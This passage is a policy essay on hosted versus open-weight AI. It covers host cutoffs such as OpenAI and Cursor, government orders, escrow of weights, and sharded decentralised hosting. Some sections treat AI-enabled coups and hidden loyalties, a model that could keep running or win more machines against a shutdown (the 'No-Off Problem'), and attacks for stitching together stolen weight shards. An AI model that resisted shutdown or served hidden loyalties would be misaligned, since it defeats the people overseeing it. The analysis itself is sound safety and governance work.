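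### Two earlier warnings about software

In his 2010 essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?*, Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected to online services that do work people could do with their own programs, such as editing a document. People who buy an ordinary closed program can't read or change its code, but they have a copy. Users of these services don't, and they also have to hand over their data and accept every change the operator makes. Stallman came to call this "service as a software substitute" and advised people to refuse it. He had no such objection to renting a server and choosing the software on it.

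By his test, people give up control of their own computing when they ask a hosted model to summarise their private letters, but keep it when they run Llama 3.1 on rented processors, even though the rental company could still switch the processors off.

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, described a similar loss of control over devices in *The Future of the Internet* (2008). He called a device "tethered" if its maker can go on changing it after the sale. In one of his examples, the satellite television company EchoStar lost a patent case to its competitor TiVo. In 2006, a Texas court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function on most of the disputed video recorders, including those already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have carried it out through its satellite link. No court would have ordered a maker of old-fashioned video recorders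 to go to every customer's house to disable them. Zittrain argued that when a company can control a device remotely, it is more likely to be ordered to do so.

He also predicted that people would accept tethering out of fear. A computer that can run any program can also run viruses, so worried users would choose locked devices and lose the freedom to experiment. Supporters of network-only AI likewise ask people to give up their own copies for safety.

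Both warnings apply to AI, but Stallman's remedy works less well for AI than for ordinary software. Almost anyone can run their own word processor, while the largest models need hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Stallman also treated people's computing as their own business. That is reasonable for editing a letter, but the argument for hosting AI is about capabilities that users could use to harm others.

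### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several companies. On 14 August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models, including Astra, in the meantime.

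OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, the company had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI chose the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

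Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, he said OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Developers could also have kept using the models in Cursor by opening their own accounts with OpenAI or going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

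The cutoff never happened. On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December, the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, keeps OpenAI's models and gains Astra, while OpenAI gets stronger protections over how SpaceX uses the models and their answers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Neither company has disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, 2026, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

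OpenAI had a legitimate complaint. Musk had acknowledged in court that xAI used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and a host that wants to prevent distillation must be able to refuse companies that practise it. But SpaceX also competes with OpenAI, and cutting off Cursor would have made a competitor's product less attractive. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and they can't judge the settlement because nobody has published the new protections. Clubic cites TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

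AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes two earlier cases. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another programming tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access after finding that OpenAI employees had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. A company that develops and hosts a model can therefore decide which competitors may use it.

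Cursor lost its security as a customer when it got a new owner, because its contract with OpenAI let OpenAI withdraw if that happened. Customers run the same risk when a host changes owners. In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI, including the Grok models, the Colossus supercomputer and the social network X, so people who had chosen xAI as their host now depended on SpaceX. Large customers could ask for contracts that protect them from such a change, for example by guaranteeing a year's service on the old terms if someone buys the host.

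### Prices, retirements and records

Hosts also make decisions that affect lawful customers without singling anyone out. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and several other models for removal from its API on 11 December 2026. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave its usual six months' notice, and versions that customers had fine-tuned would stop working on the same day.

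OpenAI recommends that users of GPT-5 mini move to GPT-6.1 Terra. According to TecAdmin, this quadruples the price of input tokens and raises the price of output tokens by 150%. A company that sends a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million would pay $2,000 for Terra, up from $650 for GPT-5 mini. It could switch to the smaller GPT-6 Luna for $200, if Luna does the job well enough. Newer models are often better value, but the host decides when to retire the old ones.

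Since 1 December, Google has redirected requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' programs keep working, but the answers and prices change. This is convenient for a shop's chatbot but dangerous for a hospital that has tested only the old model. A downloaded model avoids these problems because its publisher can't retire it.

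The records that help investigators after an incident also give others power over users. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times's copyright case against it. The order covered many people who were unconnected with the case and had deleted their conversations on purpose. OpenAI opposed the order but had to obey because it held the records. Its duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

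### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to show their most capable models to the US government before release. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes three parts: stronger cyber defences for federal systems and critical infrastructure, a voluntary framework for early review, and more prosecutions of crimes committed with AI. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the government would see a model up to 30 days before its wider release.

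Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but put it off, saying he disliked parts of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and others in the technology industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final order doesn't require developers to get a licence or any other approval.

A developer that waits for the government's prerelease review could still delay its launch by a month. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) calls the order voluntary "on paper" and warns that it may affect when customers get new models. Outsiders would struggle to prove that the government had delayed a particular model, because a company can postpone a launch without giving a reason.

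A company that sells to the government or fears its regulators also takes a risk by refusing such a request. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. Developers therefore know that a government that asks for cooperation may be able to compel it.

The order also affects who gets a new model first. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that companies accepted as "trusted partners" may receive early access, but that the government may ask them for sensitive information and ongoing cooperation. For a security company, a month with a model its competitors can't use could be valuable. Early access for defenders makes sense if attackers will soon have the same abilities. But if officials choose the defenders without publishing their criteria, they can reward companies that please them.

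A review before release matters even more for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Officials who want to influence open weights have to act early, when the evidence of danger is weakest.

### Countries that depend on foreign hosts

The Fable 5 order initially covered every foreign national, so it applied equally to a hospital in Canada and an army laboratory in China. It showed other governments that the US can cut off access to an American model within hours and without consulting its allies.

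Foreign customers could already lose ordinary software in this way. In July 2025, Microsoft, an American company, suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, to comply with European Union sanctions. India had imposed no sanctions on Nayara. The refiner sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

A government can reduce this dependence by running an open-weight model in its own data centres. Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre built their own model, Apertus, and released it in September 2025 along with the data and code used to train it. The largest version has 70 billion weights, so it is far less capable than the best models, but no foreign company or government can withdraw it.

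Countries that can't build their own AI models can use another country's. A European ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model depends on China for the next version but can keep using the current one. The developer may also have trained the model to favour Chinese government positions, or to write insecure code in certain situations. The ministry can test for such behaviour but might miss it if it's well hidden.

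Going by the lag that Epoch AI and AISI measured, a country that relies on public weights for this independence will usually be about four to seven months behind the best hosted models, plus the time it needs to install new ones. Most tax offices and schools could accept that delay, but a national cyber defence agency probably couldn't, since attackers may have the newer models.

A network-only rule would remove this option for the most capable models. Governments that objected to depending on American hosts could demand that a licensed host keep a copy of the weights in a data centre on their territory. Local staff could then keep the service running during a dispute, but the developer would have to trust them not to leak the weights, and the US government could still block updates. A country that was denied such a host would have a strong reason to support whoever publishes weights next.

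### The open-weights letter and its signatories

In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, Nvidia and its co-signatories make the commercial version of this argument. They write that customers who run open-weight models can control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid being locked into one provider. They warn that a few closed models would create "a small number of single points of failure" and leave critical technology under the control of a few companies.

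The signatories concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban and instead want public money and policy to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, along with shared training data and testing tools. They also ask for no "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but agree that unlawful copying of closed models is a legitimate concern.

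According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the letter started with 25 signatories, and OpenAI and Google joined a day after Nvidia's Jensen Huang shared it. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says Microsoft organised the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent US limits on open weights, which were a reasonable worry after what had happened to Fable 5.

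Many of the signatories would profit from open weights:

| Signatories | What they gain from open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell | More customers for chips and servers |
| Amazon, Microsoft, CoreWeave, Together AI | Models to host without paying to train them |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Lower costs for the start-ups they fund |
| Uber, Spotify, Siemens | Cheaper AI and more suppliers to choose from |
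| OpenAI, Google | Little direct benefit, since they mainly sell closed models |

These interests don't make the letter wrong, but they help explain why it includes no call for rules on how cloud companies treat their customers. Most organisations can't afford the hardware for the largest models, so they would rent it from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Open weights would free them from the developer but not from the cloud company. They would still benefit, because several clouds can offer the same model, which makes switching easier.

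OpenAI and SpaceX both signed the letter, which contained a warning about being locked into a single provider. Five weeks after the letter's date, OpenAI announced that it would cut off SpaceX's new subsidiary.

TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* links the letter to the dispute over whether Moonshot had distilled Claude to build Kimi K3, which it was about to release. Moonshot denied this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government supported open-source AI, but that "open source is not open season on American IP".

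Some proposals in Congress would restrict open models and others hosted ones. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which critics took to include downloading a Chinese model. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced that June, would only keep Chinese models out of federal agencies. The bill on remote access that the House passed in January 2026 would give the government more power over hosts by making clear that export law covers the use of American computing power from abroad.

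Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, whether they host their models or release the weights. It doesn't forbid open release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to conflicting with open release because it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. After open-source developers protested, the legislature limited this duty to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

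Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. This argument is convincing for a ban that only one country adopts, but it doesn't address models that are too dangerous to publish, where a country gains nothing worthwhile by publishing first.

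### Does publishing weights spread power?

Shevlane expected the complaint that his proposal would concentrate power in AI companies, and he gave two replies. The first uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom, which lets people act as they like, and a power, which lets them change what others are allowed to do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no power over how others use it.

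Suppose a town wants to stop people from using AI to make fake nude pictures of its residents. If everyone has a copy of the image generator, each resident can choose not to make such pictures but can't stop a neighbour from making them. If a host runs the only copy, the town can try to persuade or compel the host to block such pictures. Shevlane therefore distinguishes two meanings of "democratising" AI: letting many people use it, and letting them decide together how people may use it. Publishing the weights achieves the first but makes the second harder.

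This is a good argument for having someone in control, but it doesn't show that users would have that control. OpenAI's customers had no vote on whether to cut off Cursor. Hosting makes collective decisions possible, but the host's owners make the decisions unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Shevlane accepts this and says controlled access should be part of a wider system of governance. He compares hosts to shops that may not sell alcohol to children, where the government sets the rule and the shop enforces it.

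The freedom to use a copy also gives customers some indirect influence over hosts. A host has to treat its customers better if they can leave for a good open-weight model. This influence is weaker for the newest capabilities, which have no public equivalent for several months.

Shevlane's second reply is that free copies may mostly help people who are already powerful. When handcuffs became widely available, ordinary people didn't gain the power to arrest anyone, because only the police have legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employee can't demand to monitor the boss with surveillance software. AI may be most useful to organisations that already have authority, data or money.

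The comparison fits surveillance tools well and general-purpose language models less well. A tenant needs no special authority to use a language model to understand an eviction notice. The model may help the tenant more than the landlord, if the landlord already has a lawyer. Money still matters, since a company can run thousands of copies where a person runs one. Hosting doesn't remove that advantage, because the company can buy thousands of times as many tokens. It can add to the advantage if large companies get restricted capabilities that the tenant can't have.

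Shevlane suggests that a host could refuse governments that want to use AI for repression. This is plausible for foreign governments, but a host would find it much harder to refuse its own government, which can threaten the host's staff with prosecution. Citizens of the host's country may therefore be the people most exposed to abuse of a hosted model.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most extreme form of this danger. People who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a few leaders might be able to seize power without them. Davidson and his colleagues worry about systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with hidden loyalties, and leaders who alone have access to the most capable models.

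Concentrated hosting makes the last of these more likely. The head of a hosting company, or a president who controlled the company, could use the strongest model with its safeguards off while everyone else had a weaker or filtered version. Outsiders would not be able to detect this private use from proofs about the public service.

Publishing weights would only partly help the opponents of such a group, who would have a model about half a year older and probably far less computing power. The group could also keep its newest model to itself, regardless of the rules for older ones. Open weights limit how long an advantage lasts, which could matter in a slow takeover of institutions but not in a sudden coup. They would also give aspiring dictators elsewhere a tool that a responsible host might have refused them.

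Davidson and his colleagues recommend sharing the strongest capabilities with several independent groups, auditing models for secret loyalties, and adopting rules against helping with a coup. All three are compatible with hosting. For example, a parliament and the courts could have access to the same models as the president, while an outside auditor checks that nobody secretly uses an unfiltered version. A single company that answers to one government would provide none of these protections.

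### Making hosts answerable

Lawmakers could start with a duty to serve. Telephone companies traditionally have to accept every customer who pays the published price. An AI host can't accept everyone, because the argument for hosting is that the host can turn attackers away. A narrower duty would let it refuse customers only for published reasons, such as misuse or non-payment, and never because they compete with it.

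The Cursor case shows how hard this would be to enforce. OpenAI accused SpaceX's companies of breaking contracts, partly by distilling OpenAI's models. Defending against distillation can look the same as trying to weaken a competitor. A regulator would have to examine the evidence and consider whether a milder measure, such as limiting the number of requests, would be enough. Musk's admission under oath would have counted in OpenAI's favour.

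Existing law offers limited help to customers whose provider stops serving them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers only when they choose to leave a provider.

Notice periods are easier to define. Cursor had 76 days, and users of GPT-5 had six months. Users of Fable 5 had none, because the government's order took effect immediately. Hosts need to be able to act at once against a real danger, but they could also falsely claim a danger to avoid giving notice. A law could let them suspend a customer immediately but require them to show their evidence to an independent reviewer within, say, three days. If the reviewer found no danger, the host would have to restore access for the normal notice period.

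Customers who are wrongly refused also need a way to appeal. An appeal that takes a month would not have helped Hugging Face's defenders, who had to find another model in the middle of an attack. A host could keep staff on call for urgent cases and leave ordinary access open while it reviews a request for restricted abilities. It should also tell customers which rule they broke. When a full explanation would teach attackers how to avoid the filter, the host could give the details only to the reviewer.

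Shevlane would let an outside body set the standards, either a government regulator or an independent group from civil society. Meta has tried something similar for social media. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts. Meta has to carry out those rulings but can reject the board's advice on wider policy, and it funds the board through a trust.

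A board for AI access would need more independence than that. Several hosts could pay into a common fund so that no single company could threaten the budget, and different institutions could appoint the members. The board would also need technical staff and access to the logs. It still couldn't protect customers from a lawful government order. But it could publish how many orders the host received and challenge doubtful ones in court, which Anthropic had no time to do before it withdrew Fable 5.

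None of these measures helps if the host goes bankrupt or simply stops. Software companies sometimes leave their source code with a third party, called an escrow agent, which hands it to customers if the company fails. Handing a dangerous model to customers would defeat the purpose of hosting, so an agent would have to pass it to another licensed host:

1. The developer encrypts a copy of the weights and publishes a fingerprint of the original file.
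2. It splits the key into five shares, of which any three are enough to rebuild it, and gives each to a different trustee.
3. If the host fails, or a court finds that it has unlawfully stopped serving, three trustees give their shares to a successor.
4. The successor decrypts the weights, checks them against the fingerprint and restarts the service.

Suppose each trustee has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If a single trustee held the whole key, the chance of a leak would be 10%. With five trustees, at least three would have to be corrupt, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. The same calculation applies if each trustee has a 10% chance of being unavailable in an emergency. These figures are too optimistic if one government can give orders to all five, so the trustees should be in different countries.

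Escrow has drawbacks. The successor needs enough processors to run the model, and somebody has to pay to keep them available. The trustees should test the stored copy occasionally, since a dishonest developer could have encrypted the wrong file. Escrow also keeps an extra copy of the weights, which makes the model harder to destroy. If a model proved too dangerous to keep, three of the five trustees would have to delete their shares, and nobody could verify that they hadn't kept duplicates.

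## Running one model across many independent hosts

In the escrow scheme, five trustees share the key to a spare copy of a model, so none of them can use the copy alone. Sharded hosting similarly divides a running model among many independent hosts, so no single company can copy it or cut off a customer. Its proponents disagree about whether anyone could still shut such a model down.

### Buterin's decentralised AI

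Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested a version of this in a 30 January 2024 essay. He considered using blockchains and cryptography to create a single AI that other programs could trust. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, so that none can change it alone. The news site Blockhead reports that he thought a decentralised AI with a natural off switch could address fears of malicious use. According to Ben's Bites' summary, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications by Vitalik*, a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) would limit who could query the model and how often. A DAO is a group whose members vote on decisions that software on a blockchain then carries out.

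Query limits would also make it harder to find inputs that trick the model. As Blockhead explains, an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy of an open model and then attack the live system with the inputs that worked.

Vitalik Buterin considered a single trusted AI the hardest of the ways he discussed to combine cryptocurrency and AI, and warned that "it is worth treading carefully", according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* (2024). Cryptography that hides a model's calculations could multiply the computing needed for some layers by about 200, according to Blockworks' *It’s Vitalik’s birthday today — and he’s optimistic on crypto-AI integrations*. If every layer slowed down that much, a service that writes 50 tokens per second would write one every four seconds. Hiding too much also makes it easier for whoever chooses the training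 data to corrupt the model.

*ZK API Usage Credits*, a later design by Buterin and Davide Crapis, addresses the narrower problem of letting people pay for a hosted model anonymously. Each request sets a maximum price, and the server refunds any unused amount. Users keep the refunds as signed tickets and prove, without identifying themselves, that their funds cover their spending. This could limit queries without identity checks, but one server would still run the model.

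In February 2026, Buterin described Ethereum as an economic layer that could make decentralised AI viable, according to ForkLog (2026). Many existing projects have decentralised little beyond payments. Mafrur (2025) reviewed leading platforms that combine AI with cryptocurrency and found that many depend heavily on computing done outside the blockchain. If that computing runs on one company's servers, that company still hosts the model.

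### Paying strangers to train a model

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) proposed decentralising the computing itself. Alexander Long works at Pluralis Research, which develops technology for training models over the internet. He argues that closed models concentrate power in a few companies, while open release can't last because nobody recovers the cost of training. In Protocol Learning, many participants train a model together, and each owns a share of it in proportion to the computing they contribute. Owners can use their share or sell access to others.

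Long expects payment to attract far more computing than volunteers would provide. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 billion billion calculations per second) in March 2020. Meta alone planned to buy 350,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2024, with a theoretical peak of about 350 exaFLOPS. But Bitcoin miners, who are paid, use far more power than those processors would, averaging about 17 gigawatts in 2022 compared with 0.24 gigawatts for the processors.

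The Bitcoin figure shows that people will buy a great deal of hardware if it earns them money, but not that they could train a leading model. Miners use specialised chips that can't train models, and their machines hardly need to communicate, whereas machines that train a model together exchange data constantly. Long gives typical speeds of 100 megabytes per second for the internet and 200 gigabytes per second inside a data centre. He points to methods that reduce this traffic, but in 2024 no system combined them with everything else that open participation requires, such as tolerating hosts that cheat or leave without warning.

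Ownership has value only if participants can't copy the whole model. A company with all the weights could run the model in one data centre more cheaply than the network could, and take the network's customers. The weights therefore have to stay secret for commercial reasons, whether or not the model is dangerous.

Participants also have to do the work they're paid for, and not just send made-up numbers. Long suggests that they pay a deposit, which they lose if a spot check finds false work. Suppose a cheat saves g on each task, the protocol checks a fraction c of tasks, and the deposit is D. Cheating loses money on average if:

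c × D > (1 − c) × g

If faking a task saves a host $1 and the protocol checks one task in 100, the deposit must be more than $99 to make faking unprofitable on average. Larger deposits let the protocol check fewer tasks, but they exclude people who own a processor and have little cash.

### Pieces that soon stop fitting together

Splitting a model across hosts doesn't keep it secret for long if the hosts come and go. An attacker could run one part, save its weights, leave, and rejoin under another name to run a different part. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, which Long wrote in 2026 with seven colleagues at Pluralis, aims to make a set of weights collected this way useless.

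The protocol divides the model's layers into consecutive stages. A host of the first stage processes a request and passes the resulting list of numbers to a host of the second, and so on until the last stage produces the next token. Each stage runs on several hosts, called replicas, in case one fails.

Every 30 seconds or so, neighbouring stages change their weights. They use a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another, and its inverse, which turns the second list back into the first:

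1. The earlier stage generates a random matrix and its inverse, and sends them to the later stage.
2. The earlier stage combines the matrix with the weights that produce its output.
3. The later stage combines the inverse with the weights that receive that output.
4. Both delete the matrix and its inverse.

The two changes cancel out, so the whole model gives the same answers as before. In a miniature example, each stage has a single weight, and the protocol multiplies the first by a random number and divides the second by it:

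| Time | Random number | First stage | Second stage | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 0.15 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |

A thief who saved the first stage at time 1 and the second at time 3 has 10 and 0.3, which multiply to 3 instead of 6. To repair the copy, the thief must multiply by the random numbers from times 2 and 3. The thief took part in the change at time 3 and so knows that number, but the hosts have deleted the one from time 2. The thief could correct for a single change, so newcomers have to wait for two changes before they receive a stage.

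The transformer, the usual design for language models, gives extra protection. Each layer adds its input to its output, so the input also bypasses the layer's main calculation. The protocol has to apply a matrix to this bypass that depends on the changes at both ends of the stage, so a thief needs every stage from nearly the same moment. Without the bypass, a thief would still need each pair of neighbouring stages to match, but could collect different pairs months apart.

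### What the tests showed

Long and colleagues tested the method on two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. After 10,000 changes, the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had risen by less than 0.01. With a change every 30 seconds, the smaller computations and transfers added about 3% to the response time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to memory use for the Llama model.

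Rounding errors accumulate with each change. When Long and colleagues stored the weights only at the low precision common in commercial services, the models eventually became unusable. They solved this by applying each change to a high-precision copy on disk and loading a rounded version. At one change every 30 seconds, a service would make 10,000 changes in three and a half days and more than a million in a year. Their formula suggests the error would still be only about one part in 10,000 after a year, but they didn't run the test that long.

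The overhead may not stay small in a large model. Generating the random matrix takes most of the time, and that work grows roughly with the cube of the model's width (the length of the list of numbers passed between layers). A model four times as wide needs about 64 times as much work for each matrix. Hosts could prepare matrices in advance or change them less often.

The method also worked for training in small tests, where three versions of GPT-2 learned equally well with and without the changes, as long as the matrices only rotated or reflected the numbers. Training failed when the matrices also stretched the numbers strongly. The method doesn't work with every training procedure. Adam, a very common one, stores squares of past adjustments. Squaring a number removes its sign, so Adam's records can't be converted to match the changed weights.

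To simulate a theft, Long and colleagues joined stages of the Llama model taken at different times. At first, the stitched copy predicted text about as badly as an untrained model. Repairing it with further training took at least 60% of the text needed to train the model from scratch to the same standard, and about 80% for a higher standard. The excludability ratio for this attack is therefore at least 0.6, so a thief would save at most 40% of the cost of training.

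However, this test broke the connections between all the model's layers. A thief who obtained several neighbouring stages from the same moment would have fewer connections to repair and might need much less training. Long and colleagues also ran everything on one machine, without real networks or attackers who study timing. They all work for Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in the method's success.

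They acknowledge a more dangerous attack. If the same input passes between two stages at two times, a thief who sees the numbers both times can calculate the missing matrix. A complete copy would then cost almost nothing compared with training. They consider the attack impractical because requests vary so much that the same input is unlikely to recur, and because the protocol could detect a host that sent false numbers to create a match.

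But an attacker can also be a customer and choose the inputs. They could send the same long prompt on different days and record the numbers whenever it passed through a machine they controlled. For the 1-billion-weight Llama model, whose lists contain 2,048 numbers, a prompt of a little over 2,000 tokens could be enough. If the protocol sent the prompt to other hosts, the attacker could try again. Refusing repeated prompts or adding random noise to the numbers might prevent this, but either measure would inconvenience honest users. This attack hasn't been tested, so the 60% figure applies only to attackers who don't use it.

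### The chance of a complete copy

Long and colleagues also estimate the chance that an attacker is assigned every stage at nearly the same time:

chance of a copy ≈ (T − 2) × (3pR)^S

Here p is the attacker's share of all nodes (the participating machines), R is the number of replicas of each stage, S is the number of stages, and T is the number of changes. The attacker can match stages from three consecutive time steps, which gives 3R chances to hold each stage. The exponent S is there because the attacker needs all S stages, and the T − 2 is there because the attacker can try again in almost every step.

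Suppose the model has 16 stages with four replicas each, and the protocol changes the weights every 30 seconds for a year, so T is 1,051,200. With 1% of the nodes, 3pR is 0.12, and 0.12^16 is about 1.8 × 10^-15. Multiplying by T − 2 gives about two in a billion.

The chance grows very quickly with the attacker's share. The simple formula is an approximation that fails for larger shares, where it can give probabilities above 1. The fuller version in the paper, from which Long and colleagues derive it, avoids this:

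| Attacker's share of nodes | Simple formula | Fuller formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 2% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 3% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 4% | Above 1, so no use | 24% |
| 5% | Above 1, so no use | 98% |

An attacker with 1% of the nodes is very unlikely to get a copy within a year, while one with 5% almost certainly will. A protocol can't determine which case applies if it can't distinguish 50 accounts owned by 50 people from 50 owned by one company.

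Splitting the model into 32 stages instead of 16 cuts the chance of success for an attacker who controls 5% of the nodes from 98% to about 1 in 60,000. But each request then has to pass through twice as many machines.

The formulas assume that the protocol repeatedly draws hosts at random from a pool much larger than the number it needs. The example uses only 64 hosts at a time (16 stages × 4 replicas). If the pool contains 1,000 nodes, 936 of them are waiting, and somebody has to pay them or persuade them to wait unpaid. If all 1,000 worked at once, each stage would have about 62 replicas, and an attacker with 1% of the nodes would have far more chances to hold each stage.

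The estimate is too pessimistic about how many draws an attacker would get. Long and colleagues recommend that hosts keep the same stage for as long as they participate, which would allow many fewer draws than the formula counts. The estimate is also too optimistic because it treats the hosts as independent. Someone who bribed or hacked one host in each of the 16 stages could copy all the pieces at the same moment, so the pieces would fit together. A cloud company might also be able to reach the weights on every machine it rents out. If hundreds of participants rented from the same company, its share could be well above 5% even if each customer's was tiny.

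### The No-Off Problem

Buterin hoped that a decentralised AI would have a natural off switch. Long fears it would have none, a risk he calls the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to its own data centre, but a shared model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to cover all its stages. To stop it, they would all have to withdraw at about the same time and give up their income. New hosts could also join to earn the money that others had refused. Long also considers a model capable enough to persuade people to give it more machines. He regards the No-Off Problem as the most serious long-term risk of his proposal.

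He suggests an emergency measure for a model still in training. Outsiders could join the network and deliberately submit bad work, giving up their deposits to ruin the result. This would fail if the protocol could easily detect all false work, and he says the only option left might then be to disrupt the physical network. Bad training updates also wouldn't damage a finished model, because its weights no longer change, though false results during use might disrupt its answers.

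An authority can stop such a model without stopping every host, because the model can't run if every replica of any one stage is offline. In the example with 16 stages and four replicas of each, stopping the four hosts that run one stage is enough, whereas stealing a copy takes 16 cooperating hosts, one from each stage. But the protocol hides which hosts run which stage, so the authority might have to stop many more than four.

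Anyone trying to shut the model down would also have to act quickly, because if one replica survives, a waiting host can copy its weights and replace the others. A model the size of the largest Llama 3.1, at 405 gigabytes, would have about 25 gigabytes in each of 16 stages. A new host could download one stage in about three and a half minutes at one gigabit per second.

If all four replicas of a stage disappear, the model may be difficult to restart. An old backup of that stage no longer fits its neighbours, for the same reason that a thief's pieces don't. The remaining hosts could train a replacement stage, which should take much less compute than training the whole model. Alternatively, the protocol could keep up-to-date backups, which would make the model more reliable but give thieves another target.

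The number of replicas affects both risks. The table compares four replicas of each stage with 20, which a more popular service might need. Under the table's assumption that each host has an independent 50% chance of obeying an order to stop, the chance that at least one of the 16 stages loses all R of its replicas is 1 − (1 − 0.5^R)^16.

| | 4 replicas | 20 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts running the model | 64 | 320 |
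| Fewest hosts that can copy it | 16 | 16 |
| Fewest hosts that can halt it | 4 | 20 |
| Chance that the order halts it | 64% | 1 in 66,000 |
| Chance that an attacker with 1% of nodes copies it within a year | 1 in a billion | 96% |

Adding replicas therefore makes the model easier to steal and harder to stop. The operators could instead run five separate networks of 64 hosts, each with its own random matrices. Pieces from different networks wouldn't fit together, so the chance of theft would still be tiny, at about five times that of a single network. The order to stop would have an 11% chance of halting all five.

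### An off switch by design

A group that knows and trusts its hosts could arrange them so that the model is easy to halt. Suppose 16 institutions in different countries each run all four replicas of one stage. Any one institution could stop the model by switching off its four machines, but it would need the other 15 to copy the model. This would be close to the off switch Buterin had in mind, and it wouldn't require a vote.

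It would also create 16 single points of failure. If each institution were available 99.5% of the time and their failures were independent, all 16 would be available at the same time only 92% of the time. The service would be down for about 28 days a year, compared with less than two for a single host. One hostile government could also stop the model worldwide.

Giving two institutions replicas of each stage would solve most of these problems, because both would have to fail or refuse before the model stopped. With the same availability, the service would be down for about three and a half hours a year. In an emergency, though, two institutions would have to agree to halt it, and they might disagree about the danger. Any arrangement that protects a model from unjustified shutdown also makes a justified one harder, because the machines work the same way whatever the reason for stopping them.

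### Rules, votes and courts

Long wants the people who create a model to govern it together. No single owner could remove its safeguards and run the altered model, because other participants would hold the rest of the weights. This is an advantage over open weights, whose safeguards anyone can pay to remove. He also thinks smaller countries could contribute computing power and own part of a leading model instead of depending on foreign companies. No single government could then cut them off as easily as the United States cut off users of Claude Fable 5.

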